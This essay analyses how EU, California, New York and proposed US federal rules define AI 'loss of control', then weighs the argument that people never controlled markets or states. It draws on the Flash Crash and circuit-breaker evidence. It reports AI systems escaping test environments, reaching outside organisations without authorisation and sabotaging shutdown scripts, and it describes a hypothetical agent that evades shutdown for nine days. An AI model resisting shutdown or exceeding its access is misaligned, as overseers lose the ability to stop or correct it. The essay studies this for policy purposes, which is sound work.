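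The drafters didn't specify how often a shutdown may fail before control stops being reliable, mainly because they left the acceptable level of risk to the companies. Each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must then justify the tiers and add a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to set these tiers in advance, so they can't easily relax them just before a release (CSET, 2025).

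A single failure rate would also produce different numbers of failures at different companies. If 99.9% of shutdown orders work, a company that gives ten orders a year can expect one failure in a century, while one that gives a million orders a day can expect a thousand failures daily. But without a set figure, one company could accept a failure in every hundred orders while another accepts one in every million, and both could follow the Code if they justified their choices.

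The tiers also share a weakness with company policies. The Code defines loss of control by what people can do, but it requires companies to define their tiers "in terms of model capabilities". Companies may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to misbehave, but the rule on tiers doesn't require them to measure how quickly their staff can stop a model.

Part of the Code uses a moving baseline. A company can skip outside evaluation of a new model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference may be a suitable model sold before the Code appeared, or one that has since passed a full assessment. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model served as the reference for the next, these gains could add up.

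The definition concerns "a model", so it leaves out human control over institutions and the course of society. The drafters list concentration of power and threats to democratic processes as examples for companies to draw on when looking for further systemic risks, but don't class them as loss of control.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature first tried a more direct approach. SB 1047, a bill it passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model system-wide, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the later bill. An inspector could have tested that ability by timing a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought that covering only the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". The Future of Privacy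 Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the shutdown requirement and focuses on disclosure.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

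- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is therefore never enough by itself. The law is also unusually clear about whose control counts, but it includes only developers and users, so a coup carried out with obedient AI would not count as evading control. Another clause excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

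The words "single incident" exclude slow losses and perhaps repeated ones. If 1,000 agents each caused $2 million of damage in separate incidents, the total would be $2 billion, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.

SB 53's provision on dangerous information excludes information that people can get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks). New foundation models don't change what is excluded, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces this approach to Newsom's expert group, which recommended comparing AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. The law makes no such comparison for evading control.

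A separate list determines which "critical safety incidents" developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
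- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law doesn't define "loss of control", although the third item depends on the term. The Future of Privacy Forum describes that item as also covering major property damage, but the enacted text mentions only death and bodily injury. Late amendments had restricted some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presents as one of several concessions to opponents. Only the fourth item can apply before any harm occurs, and it concerns only the developer's control, so it wouldn't cover a model that deceived a user.

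### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act originally used broader wording. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a "safety incident" under that version as an event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including harm from a model's autonomous behaviour. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

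The amendment replaced the definitions with California's, almost word for word. The main difference is the reporting deadline. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe one has. Both states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

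### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things: behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts the means of overseeing it or shutting it down, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner" that harms humanity.

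The first six alternatives set no minimum for harm, duration or difficulty of recovery, and the bill counts any "model, program, or tool" in the field as an AI system, so the wording could cover ordinary software faults. For example, a spam filter that deletes an invoice it should have kept has deviated from its operator's rules, and a chatbot that writes 250 words when its operator asked for 200 has behaved contrary to its instructions.

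A court might read the list more narrowly and infer that the first six alternatives also concern harmful behaviour, because the seventh begins with "otherwise" and mentions harm to humanity. The list does not make that limit explicit, though one more clause would have done so.

The bill is not law. Senators introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no later action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

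### An agent that runs for nine days

Suppose a large developer runs an AI agent on a rented server to process orders for business customers. The agent uses a frontier model that the developer also sells in Europe, California and New York. Staff tell the agent to stop, but it keeps running and restarts whenever they close the program. Nine days later, the hosting company switches off the server. By then, wrong orders have cost customers $2 million, but nobody has been hurt.

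Article 14 doesn't apply, because processing orders isn't a high-risk use. If the agent had been screening job applicants, the failed shutdown would be evidence that the developer hadn't designed the system properly.

The incident fits the Code's definition of loss of control because for nine days the developer's staff could neither direct the model nor shut it down. That makes it relevant to the developer's next risk assessment, but the Code doesn't require developers to report every loss of control. The developer would have to report this one only if $2 million in losses counts as "serious harm to property", a term with no set dollar threshold.

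Under California and New York law, the agent has evaded its developer's control, but the $2 million in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer doesn't have to report the loss of control because it injured nobody. The incident could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk if the same model might do far more damage elsewhere.

The agent meets at least three of the alternative criteria in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because it disobeyed instructions, deviated from its operators' rules and subverted a shutdown. Even if the bill were law, the developer wouldn't have to report the incident. Instead, the Department of Energy would test models to find out how likely such incidents are.

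Small changes to the story produce different results.

| Change to the incident | Report under the Code? | Report in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only if the harm to property is "serious", within 15 days | No |
| A worker breaks a finger on a conveyor that the agent started | Probably not for the finger, unless it counts as serious harm to health | Yes, because loss of control caused bodily injury |
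| The model copies its own weights to another server | Yes, within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No, unless someone is hurt or the deception rule applies |
| The agent sends false messages that it has stopped | No separate duty | Yes, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The copied weights are the most worrying change, because switching off the first server would no longer stop the model. European regulators would hear of the copying within a week, but New York and California might not hear of it at all. The developer would have to tell both states about the broken finger. If the injury happened on the first day and the developer realised at once, its report to New York would be due while the agent was still running, but its report to California would not be due until nearly a week after the shutdown.

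The nine-day duration makes no difference under any of the five texts. A developer that reports a serious incident under the Code must tell regulators when it started and ended, but nobody has set a duration at which control counts as lost.

### The case for broad definitions

The stated purpose of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is to give Congress data so that it can regulate "on the basis of empirical testing". This is a reasonable argument for a broad definition, because a narrow one could exclude behaviour that later proves important. An incident also wouldn't lead to a penalty, since the fine of at least $1 million a day is for developers that refuse to take part in the programme or deploy a model without doing so.

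Similar reasons apply to the Code, which invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess and says its text should be interpreted by its purpose so that it keeps up with the technology. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that the Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

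Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the Hawley–Blumenthal programme "a de facto regulatory scheme", because developers would have to hand over information or face a penalty, and predicts that it would grow from gathering data into active regulation. The Department of Energy could ask for a model's code, training data and weights. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new funding. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear shared definition, legal frameworks may fail to target the right threats.

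A broad definition can also make the data misleading. Suppose the department runs 10,000 tests, in which models ignore a formatting rule 300 times and subvert a shutdown three times. The rate of loss-of-control scenarios is 3.03%. A year later, formatting failures have halved to 150 and subverted shutdowns have doubled to six, so the rate has fallen to 1.56%. Congress might conclude that AI had become easier to control, even though the more dangerous behaviour had become more common. The department could avoid this by counting each of the seven alternatives separately.

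California's definition, by contrast, is too narrow to give officials much warning. If six models subverted a shutdown in ordinary use and injured nobody, their developers would have to report it to the state only if the models had also deceived them in a sufficiently dangerous way. The narrow wording does suit a law that fines companies for failing to report.

### Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

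The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would then become mandatory. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how companies must give access and how the Commission runs proceedings that may end in a fine. Pisonero Hernández also reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100.

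The first cases concern two incidents from the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models and covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

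The European Commission has used the phrase "loss of control" in this period without defining it. Its *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". If the phrase refers to the summer's escapes, the Commission is using a much lower threshold than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which counts control as lost only when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

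Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that cites people familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

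The Commission has to show that the Act applies before it can fine anyone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour in private and might do so less often if every bad result brought in a regulator.

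Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code partly supports this view, since companies that sign it agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on sale. But a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. Article 2(8) may be more useful to the Commission, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The developers presumably meant to run these tests in closed environments, but their models hacked real organisations. It would make sense for the exclusion to cover what happens inside a test and to end when a model reaches someone who never agreed to take part.

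This dispute would be less likely in California. SB 53 covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and large developers have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Its deception rule exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceived its developer during an ordinary coding test could still cause a reportable incident.

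If the Commission establishes that the Act applies, it may not have to decide what loss of control means. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could fine a company for failing to prepare for an escape, even if its engineers could have stopped the agent within a minute. Companies would have a strong reason to build better test environments, but they still wouldn't know how often a shutdown can fail before control no longer counts as reliable.

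## The objection that there was no control to lose

Laws and company policies on AI assume that somebody has control today that AI could take away. Several writers reject this assumption. Some think people never controlled technology, which would make warnings about losing control mistaken. Others think people gave up control to companies, governments and markets centuries ago, so the warnings would come too late.

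### Fishing boats and Facebook

Lee (2021) answers the question in his title, *Are We Losing Control?*: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." One of his reasons is that "we" doesn't refer to anyone who could have control. He finds it "patently absurd" that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything, and asks whether the word is supposed to mean Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors or politicians.

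Lee's other reason is that technology evolves together with the people who use it. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, but a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Alain concluded that the sea fashions the boats. Lee, an engineer for 40 years, sees programmers in the same position as the boatbuilders. They introduce changes, but their existing tools and programming languages shape the result more than their decisions do, and users determine which products survive. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, so teenagers may have shaped it more than its engineers have. Lee uses the term "digital creationism" for the opposite view, that every feature of a technology comes from someone's deliberate decision.

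The boat example proves less than this. A Breton builder who wants a fishing boat can reliably build one, even if she doesn't know why a certain hull stays afloat. She has control over that outcome, although nobody planned the design's long history. Lee's argument is more convincing about a technology's combined effects on society. The builder can't decide how fishing will affect the coast over the next century, and Facebook's engineers were no better able to decide how the site would affect politics.

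### Markets, states and companies as older machines

*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) expands on an Economist article in which Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, compare AI with institutions that people already live under. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their makers, and they have become a popular joke about language models. Farrell argues that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too, since they are vast, impersonal systems that handle more information than any person could. A battery maker, for example, needs to know the price of lithium but not how anyone mines it. Such systems make modern life possible, but they also leave people at the mercy of something nobody fully understands.

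Shalizi therefore holds that the Singularity, the predicted moment when AI surpasses people and transforms human life, already happened in the Industrial Revolution. Farrell infers that AI won't overturn us "any more (or any less) than markets, bureaucracy and democracy have already".

*The Handover* (Runciman 2023) describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people built to make themselves safer and richer. Runciman takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 called the state an "Artificiall Man", stronger than the natural men it was meant to protect. Such agents can outlive their members and do things no individual could. Runciman calls the transformation they brought about the "First Singularity".

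The computer scientist Daniel Hillis describes nation states and corporations as "hybrid superintelligences" made of people and information technology. They know more and can plan better than any individual, and their goals can differ from those of the people inside them. Some readers of Hillis conclude that superintelligence already exists and is largely beyond human control.

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec deny that anyone can command a social system from outside. Chin and colleagues report that the two describe political systems as "turbulent ecologies" rather than machines, and say that an outsider can only "perturb" them. Watson and Brezovec draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw law, science and other parts of society as closed systems, each working in its own terms. *Mind the Gap!* (2023) explains that, on Luhmann's view, no social system can steer another.

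Some of these views are incompatible. Runciman's subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*, implies that people once had control, but Lee says they never did.

### The shared argument

None of these writers sets out the whole objection, but their views can be combined into one argument:

1. Nobody fully controls the large systems that shape people's lives, such as technologies, markets and states.
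2. Anyone who lacks full control of a system has no control of it.
3. No single person or body directs these systems on humanity's behalf.
4. Without a single controller, people have no collective control.
5. So people have no control of these systems to lose.
6. If people already lack control, AI can't make their position much worse.
7. So nobody needs to worry about losing control to AI.

Few of these writers would accept all seven steps. Lee accepts the fifth but not the seventh, because he thinks the risk of an Orwellian state is "very real". Farrell comes closer to accepting the seventh, because he regards fear of a future Singularity as a fantasy that distracts from the real effects of AI. Runciman rejects the sixth.

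It is true, or nearly true, that nobody has full control and that nobody directs these systems for humanity. The argument therefore depends on whether partial control counts as control, whether a group can have control without one person in charge, and whether losing more control would matter.

### Partial control

Lee himself provides a good reply to the second step. After saying that we never had control, he adds that we can still "nudge" technology through incentives and penalties, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. A one-degree turn puts a ship about 17 kilometres off its original course after 1,000 kilometres. A captain who uses such nudges to reach the port she chose controls where the ship goes, even if she can't stop it quickly.

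But nudges that sent the ship to a different port each time would be influence, not control. Lee's example of privacy law is closer to this. Legislators wanted to protect people's privacy, but in his view they mostly produced small print and pop-ups that make users accept the terms or leave. So the second step is false, but that alone doesn't show that people control any particular technology. Showing that requires checking whether the nudges have their intended effect.

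Watson and Brezovec might reply that even successful steering isn't control. They recommend "attunement", which means learning how a system works and shaping the conditions around it without issuing commands. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they call control, because an organisation can direct its members through constraints and incentives. They think the disagreement is partly about framing, with one side stressing the limits on outsiders and the other stressing the ability to steer that remains.

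The choice of words still matters in practice. Suppose two governments tax sugary drinks to make manufacturers use less sugar. In one country, manufacturers cut the sugar by a third, as the health ministry had planned. In the other, they pay the tax and change nothing. Watson and Brezovec could say that both governments perturbed the industry, but only the first got what it wanted. If nobody ever has control, it is hard to describe what the second government lacks, or what the first would lose if its tax stopped working.

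Luhmann's theory has a similar difficulty. *Mind the Gap!* mentions the objection that the theory is too rigid for a social world full of mixtures and leaves out determining forces such as power and economics. Runciman gives an example of such power in a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023). He says the US Treasury killed Libra, a currency Facebook planned to launch, after Mark Zuckerberg announced it. The Treasury didn't need to run Facebook or understand its inner workings to stop the project.

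### Control without a single controller

Libra does not necessarily support the objection just because one of Runciman's artificial agents stopped another, since a state can also be a means by which people act together. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, distinguishes three orders of control. The first is an individual's control over their own actions, such as eating when hungry. The second is spread across many people through prices, laws and institutions that coordinate what they do. The third is public policy, through which people intervene in the other two when enough of them dislike the results and their political institutions allow them to act.

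The Internet Governance Project calls the second order "a kind of human control", which seems too generous. The price of wheat coordinates farmers and bakers, but if nobody set out to reach that price, nobody controlled it. Coordination becomes control when people can choose a result, such as affordable bread after a bad harvest, and reliably bring it about. Public policy can do this without anyone directing each farmer and baker.

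A group can have joint control without a single person in charge. Chin and colleagues cite Nicolas Bourbaki, the invented name under which a group of mathematicians began publishing in France in the 1930s. The mathematicians wanted to put modern mathematics on a rigorous and abstract footing. They met regularly, criticised all the drafts together and reorganised much of the subject. The example refutes the fourth step, but it doesn't show that humanity controls its future, because the group agreed on what it wanted and eight billion people don't.

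Writers who say "we" can also overlook people who do have control. In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, Eagleton (2023) objects that Runciman treats humanity as a single group that willingly handed over its power. He asks whether this group includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. In his account, states served a particular class, and what happened was "Not a handover, but a smash-and-grab". If so, some people had a great deal of control over those states and used it against others. Eagleton also complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it to mean little more than "collective". An organisation doesn't become inhuman, or escape human control, just because many people belong to it.

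The same ambiguity appears in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, which asked experts whether people would control important decisions in 2035. Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design and media arts at UCLA, said humans aren't in charge of those decisions now and "rarely or never have been". Ben Waber, who runs a company that analyses workplace behaviour, expected humans to stay in control, but only "the humans with power" inside organisations. The two answers are compatible if Lunenfeld meant most humans, which seems likely because he went on to describe existing power structures taking control of AI.

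### Whether a further loss matters

The arguments for the earlier steps show only that human control is partial and uneven. The sixth step, that AI can't make matters much worse, depends on the stronger claim that people have no control left. In the invented city, humans once decided 80 of 100 important matters and now decide 60. Those 60 still matter, despite the loss of 20.

The control that remains may even matter more, because people need it to regain the rest. If a city council loses control of the budget but can still rewrite the city's charter, it can vote to restore that control. If it then loses its power over the charter too, it may be unable to reverse either loss.

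Weak institutions make AI more worrying. Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, agrees that humanity isn't a coherent political actor. On his reading of Runciman, states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI, so people need to repair their relationship with both while AI can still be constrained. A state that its citizens can barely steer is poorly suited to restraining AI.

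### People who can refuse

Farrell's comparison depends on AI being like markets and bureaucracies in the ways that matter for control. One difference is that older institutions are made of people, who can refuse an order, leave or strike. Runciman's conversation with Lewis took place just after the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman thought the dismissal showed that an organisation's internal structure can matter as much as the clever people in it. But OpenAI couldn't work without its employees, who had no vote on the board, and Altman was back within a week after most of them threatened to leave.

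Some people have much less power to refuse than others. Runciman also describes the migrant workers who built stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. They had no union and worked for low pay, with little regard given to their safety, and he compares their treatment to the use of construction materials. An objector can fairly say that being part of an institution gives such people almost no control over it. Even so, an employer that needs workers, unlike one that uses machines, has to worry that they might stop working.

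Some organisations may want AI because it won't refuse orders. Runciman compares nuclear deterrence to a game of chicken, in which a state gains an advantage by convincing its rival that it won't back down. He thinks this gives states a reason to take humans out of the process, because a robot would have no qualms about pressing the button. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* quotes Dean Ball's prediction that business managers will say "jump" and up to millions of agents will reply "how high?" By contrast, Ball said that orders lose some of their meaning at each layer of human management.

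Runciman himself writes that states and corporations have so far been unable "to escape entirely from their human origins and make-up", and that thinking machines may change this. The participation argument of Kulveit and colleagues also rests on the fact that states and corporations depend on people. Even someone who agrees that states are already a kind of machine therefore has a good reason to reject the sixth step.

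AI systems also differ from states and corporations in how easily they can be copied and how fast they can act. Runciman thinks the most important feature of modern states and corporations is that people can reproduce them almost anywhere, but he adds that no two are identical. Founding a new company from a standard template still takes staff and time. An engineer can copy a model far more quickly, and every copy has the same faults. A ministry that takes six months to change a rule gives its opponents that long to object, while an AI agent might make the same change before they hear about it.

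It may also be harder to find out why an AI system made a decision than why a bureaucracy did. Farrell points out that people can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision and make a plausible guess at the reasons. With a language model, they would have to trace the effects of its training data and of calculations that nobody can currently interpret well. A citizen who can't find out why an office refused her claim will struggle to challenge the refusal.

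The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea that AI is different in kind. It argues that machines have no values or purposes, depend on people for power and materials, and have an off switch. It places the fault for any harm they cause on the humans who built or used them. The point about responsibility is useful, but people can lose control of a machine that has no values, as a driver does with a runaway train. In the first trials of the Palisade Research experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in most runs, which stopped the script from working whether or not o3 valued staying on.

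### More power for those who already have it

Some objectors argue that AI will mostly strengthen existing powers. Lunenfeld told Pew Research Center that AI is less likely to take control by itself than to be "taken control of from the start by already existing power structures". Thomas Levenson, who teaches science writing at MIT, said in the same survey that AI is partly a way to mask existing threats to people's autonomy. Farrell expects AI to transform markets and bureaucracies and thinks it is less likely to replace them.

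AI could plausibly let executives direct their staff more closely, but this undermines the claim that there was no control to lose. The executives would be adding to control they already had, and the staff would be losing some of theirs. The objection then becomes that warnings focus on machines and overlook the people who would gain from those machines, which is a fair criticism of many warnings.

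AI also may not favour those at the top. *AI as Social Technology* gives the example of China, where senior officials judge provincial administrators partly by economic statistics, and the administrators manipulate the figures. Language models might help senior officials find out what is really happening, but their subordinates could also learn to write documents that lead the models to flattering conclusions. Either side might gain, according to the essay, depending on the technology and on how people respond to it. Smith raises a third possibility, that AI becomes self-directing and weakens both states and corporations.

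### The stock market and the tax office

The objection suggests a test for a definition of loss of control, which is to replace "AI system" with "stock market" or "tax office". If these institutions meet the definition when they are working normally, either the definition is too broad or its author must accept that society is already out of control.

| Control counts as lost when … | Stock market | Tax office |
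|---|---|---|
| a system behaves contrary to its instructions (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Yes, whenever an exchange's software misprocesses an order | Yes, whenever it sends out a wrong bill |
| people hand decisions to a system too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight (passive loss) | Yes, because many trades happen faster than a person can follow | Perhaps, if the rules are too complicated for most taxpayers |
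| people can't reliably direct, modify *or* shut down a system (EU Code of Practice, if any one failure is enough) | Yes, because nobody can reliably direct prices | Perhaps, because officials don't always carry out orders as ministers intended |
| a system is outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (2026 safety report) | No, because supervisors can halt trading and legislators can change the rules | No, because legislators can change what it collects and how |

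Limiting a definition to AI systems would exclude both institutions, but it wouldn't explain why the same situation counts as a loss of control only when AI is involved. Suppose a tax office replaces its clerks with AI agents that reach the same decisions, and taxpayers keep the same right of appeal. Someone who calls this a loss of control needs to say what people can no longer do. One answer is that clerks could refuse an unlawful order and the agents won't. Another is that the minister could retrain the clerks, but only the supplier can change the agents. Either answer improves the definition by identifying an ability that somebody lost.

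An author can also accept that present society is out of control, as those who think hybrid superintelligences already rule would. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can't warn that AI will end human control, because they think it has already ended. They would have to start from whatever influence people still have and say how much of it AI would remove.

The test must specify that the institutions are working normally, because institutions can go badly wrong, and a definition of loss of control that could never apply to an institution would be too narrow. Chin and colleagues mention cases in the Netherlands in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants as possible frauds. If an office kept making such accusations and neither the applicants nor the government could stop it, a good definition should count that as a loss of control, whether clerks or software had made the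 mistakes.

The word "normally" also biases the test toward the present, because the way markets and tax offices usually run then counts as acceptable. Someone who believes that people have almost no say over either will think the test excludes the cases that matter. Settling that disagreement would take evidence of how often people succeed when they try to change what a market or a tax office does.

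## How far people steer markets and bureaucracies

Researchers and official inquiries have studied how far people control American share trading, American federal policy and an Australian welfare agency. Their evidence concerns three abilities that are easy to confuse. *Stopping* means interrupting a process. *Steering* means choosing what the process should produce and reliably getting it. *Correcting* means finding a fault, ending it and repairing the damage. Advanced AI had little or no part in these cases, so they suggest how much control, if any, people have to lose to it.

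### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes were already down more than 4% from the previous day's close when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

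At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

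At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Some shares kept falling because many firms' systems had stopped trading and few buyers remained. A few shares sold for a penny. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

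The E-mini paused automatically that afternoon, under exchange rules that people had written earlier. The market-wide rules of the time didn't halt trading, because they required a 10% fall and the Dow Jones index had fallen about 9%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have halted trading, since that trigger didn't apply after 2:30 p.m.

Finding out what had gone wrong took months. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared after 12 days. The CFTC's list of official reports, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, dates the full findings to 30 September and an advisory committee's recommendations to the following February. In CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a trader complained that the September report recommended nothing. The report's explanation was also incomplete, as it didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a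 trader in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that day which he meant to cancel, to push prices down. He pleaded guilty the next year.

### Circuit breakers in March 2020

In 1988, after the previous year's crash, American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a steep fall. They have had trouble choosing the threshold. In 1997 the breakers halted trading at a fall of 4.5% and closed the market for the day at about 7%, which the industry decided was far too sensitive. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 10%, and the breakers then did not halt trading in the Flash Crash because the fall was just short of that.

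Under rules that the SEC approved in May 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13% below, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. If it falls 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. A separate system pauses trading in individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly.

The market-wide breakers first halted trading under these rules in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

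| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which representatives of the exchanges and their industry regulator wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms. The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. CME staff still had to halt futures trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call, which took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

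The exchanges were judging their own rules. The Working Group found that price swings subsided once trading resumed, but nobody could observe whether they would have subsided without the halts. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the economist Hui Chen says the market would probably have been fine without the halts because it showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as prices approached the trigger.

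Chen also thinks a circuit breaker can make a fall worse. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled investors who fear being stuck with shares they can't sell during a halt. As the trigger gets closer, some of them rush to sell, which makes the halt more likely. In trading data from 2013 to 2020, prices swung more sharply near the threshold, which fits the model. The Working Group rejected this "magnet effect", partly because the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and then turned back before reaching the threshold. However, a single day is weak evidence against a general tendency.

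China fared worse with its circuit breaker, which had a 5% trigger. It halted trading on two of its first four days in January 2016, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility.

Even a trading halt that works perfectly doesn't set prices. On all four days in March 2020 when trading was halted, the index fell further after it resumed. Governments and central banks had stronger tools, but the results were erratic. On Sunday 15 March the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero, and the next day the index fell 12%. On 17 March the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme, the White House backed payments to individuals, and the index rose 6%. The next day it fell 5.2%. The Federal Reserve wasn't aiming for a particular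 share price, so these falls don't prove that it failed. But although the exchanges could stop all trading within about a minute, nobody had a reliable way to set the level of the market that week.

### Whose preferences become American policy

The best-known evidence on public policy comes from Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They also recorded which powerful interest groups had taken sides and whether the government made the change within four years.

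On their own, the views of average citizens predicted policy fairly well, but their estimated effect dropped almost to zero when Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model. In that model, a policy change had an 18% chance of adoption if 20% of affluent people favoured it and a 45% chance if 80% did. The chance stayed at about 30% however many average citizens favoured it. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get the policies they want, but mostly because richer people want them too, which they called "democracy by coincidence".

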